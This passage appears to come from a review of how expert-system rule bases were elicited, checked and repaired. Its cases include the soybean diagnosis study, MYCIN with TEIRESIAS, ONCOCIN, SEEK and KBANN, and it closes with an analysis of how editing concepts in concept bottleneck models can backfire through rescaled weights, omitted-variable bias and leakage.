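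Shadbolt and his co-authors, who were known for advocating such models, admit that the result should have worried their field. They suggest that unfamiliar models may slow people down at first, and point out that the three groups differed somewhat in experience. Even the most successful group missed more than half of the knowledge available to them. When an expert edits a concept graph directly, no knowledge is lost through an engineer, which is a real advantage over the 1980s procedure.

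No method performed best in every case. After a wide review, Neale concluded in *First generation expert systems* (1988) that the choice of method should depend on the subject, the task, the expert and the engineer. He also thought builders relied too much on textbooks and on experts' own accounts of how they solved problems.

### The soybean study

In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky published a comparison of rules that experts stated and rules that a program derived from examples. The task was to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from features such as the month, the rainfall and the kind of spots on the leaves. The program, AQ11, learned from 290 diagnosed cases, and the researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 others. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains how the rules worked and gives the results.

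The experts were plant pathologists, who described how they made each diagnosis. For powdery mildew, the important signs are that it is August or September, that the leaves are abnormal and that mildew is growing on their upper surface. Low rainfall and a normal or high temperature help to confirm it. The program scores each condition between 0 and 1, averages the important ones and the confirming ones separately, and gives the two averages weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If a plant has all the important signs in August, but rainfall has been normal, the score is

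0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

In the paper's example, the same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew. The program lists every disease that passes a minimum score and is within 0.2 of the top score, so it would list powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

AQ11's rules look different from the experts' rules. One of its two alternative descriptions of purple seed stain requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no condition on color. Presumably few other diseases in the collection fit that description, so the rule separates the cases well. A pathologist would be unlikely to state it, and it could easily fail on a disease outside the collection.

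| Result on 340 cases | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diagnoses offered per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always put the right disease on the list, but in about a quarter of all cases they ranked another disease above it. So the pathologists had mostly named the relevant signs, but their rules were weaker at weighing one disease against another. Part of that weakness may have come from the researchers, who chose 0.8 and 0.2 as the weights.

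The comparison favoured AQ11 in other ways. AQ11 had 290 cases from the same source as the test cases, whereas the pathologists' rules came from their descriptions of how they worked. A fairer test would have let the pathologists try their rules on those 290 cases and revise the rules. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) add in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 had itself received some knowledge from experts, so the test compared expert knowledge combined with examples to expert knowledge alone.

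There are also doubts about the data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) includes an analysis by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who tried to reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules from the public copy of the data and could not. That copy records 144 plants as having a normal stem and also as having fallen over, most likely because someone swapped the codes for yes and no. It evidently differs from the data in the original study, so Edwards's failure to reproduce the results is not direct evidence against the published figures.

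Edwards also found that the two rules for the disease phyllosticta leaf spot differ on rainfall. The pathologists' rule requires normal or high rainfall, and the induced rule requires normal or low rainfall. The test cases of the disease had normal or low rainfall in the public data, but normal or high rainfall in a second file that Michalski's group sent her. She could not tell which file was right. If the pathologists were right and the public data were wrong, the test would have penalized a correct rule and credited AQ11 for a rule it had learned from the error.

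The study is good evidence that examples can supply the fine weighting that stated rules lack, but much weaker evidence that what the pathologists said was false. An obvious next step is to combine rules with examples, and other researchers later used neural networks to refine experts' rules.

### Stated rules against the same person's judgements

A cleaner test compares people's rules with their own decisions, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Ben-David and Mandel asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers from 0 to 4, based on each lecturer's scores on four qualities, such as the ability to interest students. The students then wrote down the rules they had used, with the explicit aim of matching their own grades. Thirty-nine students did the grading, but only 14 finished a set of rules to their satisfaction, writing about 13 rules each. Grading took most of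 them less than 20 minutes, and writing the rules took most of them more than an hour.

For each student, the researchers fitted three models to 70 percent of the grades and tested them on the other 30 percent. They measured the mean squared error, in which a prediction one grade off counts as 1 and one two grades off counts as 4. Averaged over the 14 students, the error was 0.34 for a neural network, 0.57 for linear regression, 0.59 for a method that learns from stored examples, and 1.36 for the students' own rules. The network had a lower error than the rules for all 14 students. (The averages printed in the paper are slightly lower because the totals were divided by 15.)

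The students' grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so guessing the average grade every time would have given an error of about 1. The rules did worse than that on average, although about half of the students wrote rules that did as well or better. Many students therefore did more than leave things out of their rules, since their accounts of their own judgements were less accurate than guessing the average.

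Ben-David and Mandel acknowledge that the students were not experts, that the lecturers were hypothetical, and that they treated the first draft of the rules as final, which no knowledge engineer would have done. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to what a careful engineer would get from a specialist. But the task should have been easier than most, because it involved only four features and every student had experience of judging lecturers.

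A model fitted to an expert's judgements may even be more accurate than the expert, as the psychologist Lewis Goldberg argued in 1970 and Robyn Dawes in 1979. Write the expert's judgement as J = M + e. Here M is the judgement the expert would reach by weighing the evidence in the usual way every time, and e is the variation that comes from tiredness, distraction or mood. If e is unrelated both to M and to the true outcome Y, then

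corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × sd(M) / sd(J)

where corr is the correlation and sd the standard deviation. Adding e makes J vary more than M, so the last fraction is below 1. If it is 0.8, and M has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the expert's actual judgements have a correlation of only 0.4. A simple model fitted to many judgements comes close to M, because the random part mostly averages out.

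The argument fails when e contains real insight. A doctor who notices something outside the model's inputs will sometimes be right to depart from the usual weighting, and a model that treats the departure as noise will lose that insight. Bolger, in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, found that experts did better than non-experts in many studies but also had areas of weakness. For those areas, he suggests that builders might support or replace the expert with a formal method instead of copying the expert.

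A program applies a stated rule as consistently as it applies a fitted model. The rule improves on the expert only if the expert has described the weighting accurately, and people seem to be bad at this. Shadbolt notes that even expert physicians cannot accurately assess probabilities in their own field, and that people tend to stay close to their first guess. Weight edits in a concept model therefore call for caution, because a person has to supply such a number. It is safer to ask the person to judge a few dozen cases and fit the weight to those judgements.

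### Disagreement, and 18 doctors who agreed

Ben-David and Mandel also looked for contradictions within each student's grades. They counted every pair of lecturers in which one was at least as good as the other on all four qualities but got the lower grade. They found about 85 such pairs per student, or 1.9 percent of all pairs. In most pairs, each lecturer is better at something, so the grades can't produce this kind of contradiction. With randomly chosen scores, only about a quarter of pairs can produce one, so the rate among those was nearer 7 percent. The students' written rules contradicted one another more than twice as often as their grades did.

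Those contradictions arose within a single sitting, and there is less evidence about one expert at different times. Shadbolt and colleagues mention an experiment in which an expert returned to criticise his own earlier session, but the researchers treated it as a case study and drew few conclusions from the numbers.

Two sessions on the same subject can produce conflicting rules. Shadbolt's chapter includes a card sort and a laddering session on igneous rocks, and nine rocks have a grain size in both. The grain sizes differ for three of the nine (dacite, granodiorite and microgranite). The laddering session also lists andesite among the rocks high in quartz, whereas the card sort puts it among those that may or may not contain any, which matches standard geology. Shadbolt chose the sessions to illustrate the methods, and they may involve different geologists, but an engineer who merged them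 would have had to resolve these conflicts.

Some engineers avoided such conflicts by ignoring the experts. In the 1990s, a project named Sisyphus III gave several research teams the same interviews with a panel of igneous rock specialists, to compare the teams' ways of building an expert system. The specialists differed in how they described things and in how much they knew. These inconsistencies dismayed the teams, and some stopped using the interviews and turned to textbooks and other sources.

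D'Agapeyeff gives a much more cheerful account in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*. His company, Expertech, persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. By the end, the doctors had concluded that they could agree on draft rule bases once they concentrated on explicit rules in a program, though D'Agapeyeff says the drafts were far from complete. In his experience of some 2,000 knowledge bases, experts who volunteered were fluent and enjoyed the work.

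The weekend is evidence against the idea that experts are too inarticulate or quarrelsome to produce rules. It is little evidence that the rules were any good, because D'Agapeyeff reports no test of them on patients. Eighteen colleagues in a room may also agree on what every doctor learns in training and leave out whatever they do differently. Burton and colleagues had got plausible rules from people with no expertise, so plausibility was a low standard for a draft to meet. D'Agapeyeff was also selling the software, and he admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, though there was little other evidence to compare it with. The journal's editorial, *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, called it very unclear how, or even whether, industry used the research on elicitation.

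His more specific observations are useful because they do not promote the product. Experts hold contradictory rules of thumb and don't notice until both apply to the same case, then add an exception. A mistake by a half-built program can prompt them to state a rule with factors the engineer has never heard of. They also depart from rules they would endorse. For example, British law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, and a bank's expert would in practice treat an estate of £5,200 the same way.

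### Telling the failures apart

An engineer who doubts a rule can test it by giving the expert new cases, without showing the rule's answers, and comparing the expert's decisions with those answers. If they differ even on cases like the one that prompted the rule, the rule misdescribes what the expert does. If they differ only on other kinds of cases, the rule is missing a condition, which the differences help to identify. An expert who decides reliably but can't state a rule can still supply decisions for a model to learn from. The engineer needs real outcomes to check whether the expert's decisions are right.

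In one of Shadbolt's twenty-questions sessions, a lighting expert had to find pencil marks on dark wood. The engineer derived the rule that a black fault on a dark object makes contrast a problem. But the expert had immediately added that graphite sometimes reflects light, depending on the wood, and that the right lamp can then make the marks stand out. The engineer left this condition out when writing the rule.

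An editor who deletes the foliage from the school-bus graph is also stating a general rule, and a reviewer can test it on new cases in the same way. Before accepting the deletion, the reviewer could show the editor a few dozen pictures of buses and other vehicles, with and without trees, and ask whether the trees should count in any of them.

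## How rule bases were checked and repaired

An expert can reasonably be asked to judge a few dozen new cases to check one doubtful rule, but few experts would do this for each of several hundred rules. Builders of expert systems therefore looked for checks that took less work. Those that took the least work compared the rules only with one another and needed no cases.

### Comparing the rules with one another

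ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised physicians on patients in cancer treatment trials. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the team was still writing them. It looked for four kinds of fault. Two rules conflict if both can apply to the same patient but give different answers. They are redundant if both can apply and give the same answer. A rule subsumes another that gives the same answer but has extra conditions. A rule may be missing if no rule covers some combination of conditions.

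Take four invented rules for the dose of a drug:

| Rule | Blood counts | Treatment cycle | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | First | Full |
| B | Normal | Any | Full |
| C | Low | First | 75% |
| D | Low | First | 50% |

The checker lists all four combinations of conditions and finds the rules that apply to each. With normal counts in the first cycle, A and B give the same answer, and B subsumes A. With low counts in the first cycle, C and D conflict. With low counts in a later cycle, no rule applies. An engineer might delete A and D and add a rule E, which gives 75 percent for low counts in later cycles. Every combination would then have exactly one answer, and the checker would report no problems.

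But suppose the treatment plan calls for 50 percent in the first cycle. The engineer has then deleted the correct rule and kept the wrong one, yet the table shows no errors. The checker can detect that two rules conflict, but it has no copy of the treatment plan to compare them with.

The checker also cannot detect a condition that every rule leaves out, because it builds the columns of its table from the conditions that the rules already mention. If the dose should also depend on recent radiation but no rule mentions it, the table has no column for radiation and shows no gap. The checker would also have missed the missing condition about thyroid tablets in GARVAN-ES1 for this reason.

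In one of Suwa and colleagues' examples, the checker examined rules for the drug cytoxan after an engineer had added one rule and deleted another. Among the eight possible combinations of three conditions, it found one conflicting pair of rules, one redundant pair and two combinations with no rule. The two pairs had no rule in common, so the new rule could not have caused both the conflict and the redundancy. At least one of them must have been there before the edit, and a check prompted by an edit can therefore find older mistakes too.

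The checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and duplicates, usually because someone had filed a rule under the wrong drug or treatment. Once it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense, and after discussing it, the team merged several yes-or-no conditions into one condition with several values. Suwa and colleagues give no count of the errors found, so it is hard to say how much the checker improved ONCOCIN's advice. Specialists and engineers both found its tables much easier to read than a list of rules, and that readability may have been as useful as the checks.

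People still had to decide which warnings mattered. The program assumed that every combination needed a rule, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man. Of the three kinds of inconsistency, only a conflict was certain to be an error. Redundant rules did little harm in ONCOCIN, which stopped after the first rule that worked, unless someone later edited one copy and forgot the other. In MYCIN they were more dangerous because the program added up evidence. It combined two positive certainty factors, x and y, as x + y(1 − x), so a rule worth 0.4 that someone had entered twice would count as

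0.4 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64

Later checkers covered more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for checking rule bases built with Lockheed's software. CHECK also looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

These checks are less useful for a concept model that only adds up weighted concepts. Such a model gives exactly one answer for every combination of concepts, so it can't have conflicting or missing rules. It can still count the same evidence twice if two of its concepts are nearly the same thing under different names. Its other mistakes are like the wrong dose in the example, and finding them takes some knowledge of the subject.

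### Tracing a wrong answer with the expert

TEIRESIAS, a program Randall Davis wrote for MYCIN, brought in that knowledge by starting from a case the expert thought MYCIN had got wrong. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session. The patient has a bloodstream infection, and MYCIN has named two likely bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert accepts *E. coli*, rejects *Pseudomonas*, and says that *Klebsiella* and a kind of *Proteus* are missing.

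TEIRESIAS first displays the rule that led MYCIN to include the wrong bacterium. This rule, RULE184, gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its broader category is unknown. The expert says that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have known the category, Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then shows the two rules that could have established this category and the condition that stopped each one. One failed because the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and correctly did not apply. A rule must therefore be missing, so TEIRESIAS asks the expert for one that would conclude "Enterobacteriaceae" for this patient.

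Davis argues that a question this narrow is much easier to answer than a request for everything one should know about a patient. Ripple-down rules later relied on the same advantage. The expert types that if the infection is a primary bacteraemia and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS mistranslates this into four conditions, including that the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the expert has to correct it. A program that translates a person's edit can introduce errors, so it helps to show the person the translation before using it.

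TEIRESIAS next compares the new rule with the existing ones. For each subject it keeps what Davis calls a rule model, a statistical summary of the conditions that rules on that subject usually contain. Most rules that use the site and the infection to decide the category also have a condition for where the organism entered the body, so the program suggests adding that the organism entered through the gut. The expert accepts. The program then reports that such rules usually specify an organism too, and the expert declines to add one.

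This comparison can remind an expert of a forgotten condition, but it treats the existing rules as the standard. If they all leave out a condition, the rule model does too. The comparison may also prompt an expert to add a condition to an unusual rule that was already correct.

Finally, TEIRESIAS runs the case again. The new rule corrects three errors by supplying the category, which stops RULE184 from suggesting *Pseudomonas* and lets another rule suggest the two missing bacteria.

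The demonstration was easier than a real repair. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so he knew that a single rule would fix it, and the program addresses the expert in the session as "Dr. Davis". The demonstration shows that the procedure works when a rule is missing and the expert answers every question correctly, but not how often physicians would find the right fault.

The last step also tests very little, because TEIRESIAS reruns only the case that the expert wrote the new rule to fix. RULE184 now no longer fires for any later patient who meets the new rule's conditions. If one of them does have *Pseudomonas*, MYCIN may no longer consider it, which would be a collateral error. The team's habit of rerunning old cases gave some protection against this.

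### Reasons that the rules left out

TEIRESIAS also asked the expert to explain each new rule, because MYCIN's specialists had sometimes been astonished by old rules that seemed to make little sense. In the session, Davis explained that the system had failed to conclude the category, which allowed RULE184 to reach a wrong conclusion. His explanation records which fault the rule fixed, but not why a bloodstream infection that entered through the gut points to Enterobacteriaceae, which a later editor would need to know before changing the rule.

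William Clancey discovered how much of this kind of knowledge was missing when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argues that the rules looked alike but did several different jobs, and that their authors had not recorded which part did which. One rule has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
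3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The rule concludes that the cause may be one of two bacteria. Only the fifth condition is the medical evidence that the rule is about. The first three set the context, and because MYCIN checked conditions in order, they also made it settle broad questions before narrow ones. About 40 rules followed the same pattern. The fourth condition reflects an assumption that children are not alcoholics, and it keeps the program from asking whether a child is one.

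An editor who didn't know this could easily do damage. They might delete the age condition because teenagers can be alcoholics too, which is medically sound, but MYCIN would then ask physicians about the drinking habits of infants. They might also move the alcoholism condition to the front, since the order of conditions makes no logical difference. MYCIN could then ask about alcohol before establishing that the patient had meningitis. A table of combinations like ONCOCIN's would not reveal this second problem, because it doesn't record the order of conditions.

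Other rules left out the medical reason. One rule barred prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician who knows this reason also knows to break the rule when the child could otherwise die from an infection. MYCIN could not make that exception, and an editor who saw only the rule would have no basis for adding it.

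Clancey also found that the meaning of a named concept could drift. In MYCIN, "significance" meant both that there was evidence of infection and that a laboratory culture was uncontaminated. A new rule could support "significance" for either reason, and the program's advice could still be correct. But someone who later edited a rule about significance might have only one meaning in mind. The meaning of a concept in a jointly trained concept bottleneck model can drift in the same way.

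Clancey does not count how many repairs went wrong for these reasons, and MYCIN's authors believed that it performed well without the missing knowledge. His best evidence comes from rebuilding the program as NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy for asking questions separate from the medical facts. He needed many hours with the original authors to learn what their rules were for. He admits that recording all this from the start would be an extra burden on experts, who would have to classify their own knowledge.

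A neural network is harder to edit in one respect, because no author chose to make it rely on foliage. Clancey could ask MYCIN's authors why a condition was there, but a network's editor has to find out by experiment what else in the network depends on foliage.

### Testing a change on every stored case

A rule change can have effects that nobody foresees, so it makes sense to test it on many cases. SEEK, developed at Rutgers University, made such testing a routine part of editing. It used a file of patients with known diagnoses to suggest rule changes and measure their effects. Politakis and Weiss (1982) point out in *A System for Empirical Experimentation with Expert Knowledge* that TEIRESIAS did not directly determine how a change affected the cases MYCIN had already processed.

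Its main application was a program that diagnosed seven rheumatic diseases. The rules counted "major" and "minor" findings for each disease. For example, a definite diagnosis of mixed connective tissue disease required at least four major findings, a positive test for one antibody and no positive test for another. An editor could make a rule more general by requiring three major findings instead of four, or more specific by requiring five. Each rule's conclusion had one of three confidence levels (definite, probable or possible), and the program's answer was the disease with the highest level.

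SEEK first summarised how the rules did on the stored cases. In the paper's example, they gave the right diagnosis in 89 of 121 cases, or 74 percent:

| Disease | Patients diagnosed correctly | Other patients given this diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed connective tissue disease | 9 of 33 | 0 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 42 of 42 | 9 |
| Systemic lupus erythematosus | 12 of 18 | 4 |
| Progressive systemic sclerosis | 22 of 23 | 5 |
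| Polymyositis | 4 of 5 | 1 |

The rules for mixed connective tissue disease were evidently too strict, since they missed 24 patients and produced no false positives. The rules for rheumatoid arthritis identified every patient who had it, but they also gave that diagnosis to nine who did not.

SEEK could then examine a single mistake. One patient had progressive systemic sclerosis, but the program's diagnosis was "probable rheumatoid arthritis" because of Rule 72, which requires two major and two minor findings. A rule for the correct disease also applied, but it made that diagnosis only "possible". To correct this case alone, an editor could either tighten Rule 72 or loosen another rule so that it made the correct diagnosis "probable".

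In the full set of cases, rule 72 had decided the answer in 20, and 13 of those answers were right. Disabling it could therefore correct at most seven cases and could spoil as many as 13. Some of the 13 might have stayed right because a weaker rule gave the same diagnosis, but an expert who had seen only the one misdiagnosed patient would not have known that any correct diagnoses were at risk. Likewise, before deleting a concept from a graph, an editor should know how many correct answers depend on it, as well as how many wrong ones.

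SEEK left the decision about each change to the expert. Its successor automated more of the work. *SEEK2* (Ginsberg, Weiss and Politakis, 1985) specified a language for describing how to refine a rule base, including both general methods and knowledge specific to one subject.

The rheumatology program grew from 35 rules to 147 over many rounds of testing and revision. A 1980 review found that it diagnosed 94 percent of 145 clinical cases correctly. The 74 percent in SEEK's example comes from a different set of cases, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure SEEK's effect. The builders had tested the program against a file of cases throughout its development. If the 145 included cases that had prompted revisions, the 94 percent would overstate the program's accuracy on new patients.

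Automatic editing makes this problem worse, because a program can try far more changes than a person. Suppose a change alters the results in four stored cases, and each is equally likely to become right or wrong. The chance that at least three become right is 5 in 16. Among 20 such worthless changes, about six would appear to raise accuracy, and a program that kept every apparent improvement would keep them all. Testing the changes on separate cases that were not used to choose them would expose most of these false improvements.

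Even specialists disagree about these diseases, so Politakis and Weiss accepted a stored diagnosis as correct if at least two of three rheumatologists agreed on it. If the majority was wrong about a patient, SEEK would push the rules towards the same mistake.

### MYCIN before outside judges

The MYCIN team faced a more severe form of this difficulty, because there is often no single correct prescription. A patient may die despite the best available treatment or recover despite a poor one, so outcomes were weak evidence of how good the advice was. The team instead asked specialists whether they approved of MYCIN's advice.

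In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 patients with bloodstream infections and approved of just under 75 percent of MYCIN's advice. The team then refined the rules considerably and ran a second study with ten specialists, half of them from other institutions. Approval was again about 75 percent. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, says that the team found this discouraging. Because different specialists judged the advice in each study, the edits may have improved it without raising the approval rate.

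The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and one commented that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Nobody knew what score a good physician would get from the same judges, so the team could not tell whether 75 percent was poor or close to the best achievable.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's rules for meningitis chose ten difficult cases of the disease. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and a standard format. Eight specialists from outside Stanford, who didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program, rated every prescription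 as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Stanford specialists (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
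| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating of the ten. The best of the Stanford specialists scored 62.5 percent, two ratings out of 80 behind, so the study is better evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists than that it was superior. MYCIN also covered the cause of the infection in all ten cases without prescribing extra drugs. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered the cause in every case, but they had often used two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

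This is some of the best evidence that a rule base could give expert advice after years of hand editing. Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to frequent additions and changes, which they say had kept the rules more current than any textbook. But the study didn't compare the finished program with an unedited version, so it doesn't show which edits helped.

The judges agreed with one another surprisingly little. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings and found that two judges agreed on whether a treatment was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. The judges accepted about 53.5 percent of all the treatments, so two people who accepted treatments at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time:

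0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

The judges split more closely than six to two on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. Letsinger found little to explain the disagreement. A few odd cases did not account for it, and neither did differences in the judges' strictness or school of thought. In 22 instances, a judge rated identical treatments for the same patient differently, perhaps because the doses differed, which the judges had been told to ignore.

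Letsinger also scored each judge's own treatments using the other judges' ratings. The judges averaged about 70 percent, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, since they could look at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Even so, probably no one could have reached the 90 percent approval the team originally hoped for.

So much disagreement between judges makes it hard to evaluate a single edit. Their differences could easily hide a repair that improved MYCIN's advice for one patient in ten. An edited image classifier would have the same problem if the people labelling the test pictures often disagreed. Where the correct answer is clear, as with school buses, evaluators can detect a much smaller effect.

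Clancey and a colleague, Cooper, also used the meningitis cases to test changes to the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules. They found that its decisions hardly changed over a wide range of values, and the team concluded that the exact numbers mattered less than what the rules said. This is reassuring about small weight edits, but it may not apply to other programs. MYCIN had to choose drugs that covered all the likely bacteria, and the same drugs will often do so even if the order of likelihood changes. The soybean program had to rank one disease first, and its weighting appeared to matter a good deal.

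### Letting a neural network repair the rules

A person who edits a rule has to choose the new condition or number. The soybean study had suggested the alternative of starting with the experts' rules and using examples to adjust them. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin did this with KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks).

KBANN turned each rule into a small part of a neural network. For the rule "A if B and C and not D", the network has a unit for A, with a weight of 4 on its links from B and C, a weight of −4 on its link from D, and a threshold of 6. If B and C are true and D is false, the total input is 8, which exceeds the threshold, so the unit for A switches on. If D is also true, the total drops to 4 and the unit stays off. Before training, the network therefore gave almost the same answers as the rules. KBANN then added links with weights near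 zero from the other inputs, so that training could bring in conditions the experts had left out. Finally, it trained the whole network on examples.

One test was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA that mark where a cell should start reading a gene. The researchers started with 14 rules based on the biological literature and tested them on 106 DNA sequences, half of which contained a promoter. The rules were much too strict. They rejected all 106, so they were right only about the half without a promoter.

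In a 1990 paper, Towell, Shavlik and their colleague Michiel Noordewier trained the network on 105 sequences, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every sequence. KBANN made four errors (96 percent accuracy), while an ordinary neural network trained on the same examples without the rules made eight (92 percent).

KBANN reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for the original rules and 92 percent for the ordinary network, which learned from the examples alone. The experts' rules therefore contributed about four percentage points. Most accounts of rule repair lack a control like the ordinary network, and without it the whole rise from 50 to 96 percent would be credited to the method. The four-point difference amounts to only four sequences, and another collection of DNA might give a larger or smaller one. Still, the rules seem to have helped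 the network even though they were useless as a test for promoters. They directed it to relevant positions in the DNA, and the examples corrected their excessive strictness.

The experts' rules were readable, but the trained network was harder to interpret. It had many small weights in addition to the original links, and a unit named after a rule's conclusion might no longer respond only to the conditions in that rule. To find out how training had changed the rules, someone had to translate the network's weights back into rules, and Towell and Shavlik later developed a method for doing so.

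## What theory says an edit to a concept will do

A concept bottleneck model whose last step is a weighted sum of concepts is easier to analyse than KBANN's trained network, because you can work out an edit's effect with simple arithmetic. Even then, a person can be right about a concept and still make the model worse by editing it.

### Deleting a concept from a weighted sum

Take an invented furniture classifier that scores "table" as

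1 × flat top + 1 × legs + 2 × dog

because many of the tables in its training photographs had a dog lying underneath. It also scores "sofa", and it answers with whichever class scores higher. For a photograph of a table with no dog, "table" scores 2 and "sofa" scores 3, so the answer is "sofa". A person looks at the weights, rightly decides that a dog is no evidence of a table, and deletes "dog".

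The answer is still "sofa". The photograph had no dog in it, so the deleted weight had contributed nothing, and "table" still scores 2. The weights on flat top and legs were too small because the dog weight had made up the difference during training. One remedy is to rescale the remaining weights to the old total of 4, or 2 each. "Table" then scores 4 and beats "sofa", which scores 3. Yuksekgonul and colleagues rescaled weights like this in an experiment on deleting concepts.

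The new weights also apply to sofas. A sofa with a flat top and legs might score 3.5 for "sofa" and, before the edit, 2 for "table", so the classifier labeled it correctly. The edit raises its "table" score to 4, and the classifier now labels it a table.

| Picture | "Sofa" score | "Table" score at first | With "dog" deleted | With "dog" deleted and the rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 3 | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 4 (right) |
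| Table with a dog | 3 | 4 (right) | 2 (wrong) | 4 (right) |
| Sofa | 3.5 | 2 (right) | 2 (right) | 4 (wrong) |
| Sofa with a dog | 3.5 | 4 (wrong) | 2 (right) | 4 (wrong) |

All three versions get two of the four pictures right. Weights of 1.6 each would get all four right, since every picture would then score 3.2 for "table", which beats 3 and loses to 3.5. The person's belief about dogs was correct, but it determines only one of the three weights. The other two depend on how sofas score, which the person never checked, so finding them takes examples.

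### How retraining can bring a deleted concept back

The obvious next step is to let a program refit the remaining weights to examples. This works if the examples include enough tables without dogs. If the program refits to the old data, the deleted concept's influence can return through another concept. Suppose that in the old data

y = c₁ + c₂ + noise

and that c₂ tends to rise with c₁, with a slope of 0.8. Leaving out constants, c₂ = 0.8c₁ + u, where u is unrelated to c₁. Someone deletes c₂ and refits the model with c₁ alone. Substituting for c₂ gives

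y = c₁ + (0.8c₁ + u) + noise = 1.8c₁ + u + noise

so the weight on c₁ rises from 1 to 1.8. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The display no longer lists c₂, but part of its influence is now inside the weight on c₁.

Whether refitting after a deletion does harm depends on where the model is used next. Let y be the severity of arthritis, c₁ a narrowed joint, and c₂ a label that a specialist clinic prints on its x-rays. The clinic sees the worst cases, so the label predicts severity. Suppose the model is then used at a hospital without such labels, where a narrowed joint adds 1 to the severity on average. The model refitted without c₂ adds 1.8, whereas deleting c₂ and leaving the weight on c₁ unchanged would have been correct.

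If c₂ were instead a real sign of disease that still accompanied narrowed joints at the new hospital, 1.8 would be the best weight for a model without c₂. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the editor has to know why the two concepts occurred together. An editor who deletes foliage from the school-bus graph and retrains on the same photographs may produce a network that relies on grass. Retraining on photographs of buses with no greenery around them would avoid that.

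### Leakage

A concept's predicted value often contains information beyond the concept's stated meaning, which is called leakage. Both examples assume there is none. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, explains leakage with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values cannot separate them. But the model's values are probabilities, and training can push fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs. The last step of the model can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two numbers.

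Suppose a model gives a photograph of a dog 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and correctly answers "dog". A user sees that the dog has fur and raises that value to 1. The fur value is now higher than the tail value, which is the pattern for a cat, so the model answers "cat" even though the correction was accurate. A permanent edit can go wrong in the same way. If someone deletes "fur" because both animals have it, the model loses one of the two values it needs to tell them apart.

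Joint training makes leakage most likely. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found it in what Koh and colleagues call a sequential bottleneck, where the concept detectors are trained first and the last step is then fitted to their outputs. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every picture, and a model that used only their true values would have been right half the time.

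The model was right 69 percent of the time. A detector's output depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", so pictures that all count as "not a 4" still get different values, which the last step could use. If someone corrected both concepts to zero, the last step would receive the same input for every picture and accuracy would fall to 50 percent. An editor who saw a link between "is a 4" and "even" would probably approve it, since 4 is even, but the model's answers didn't depend on that fact.

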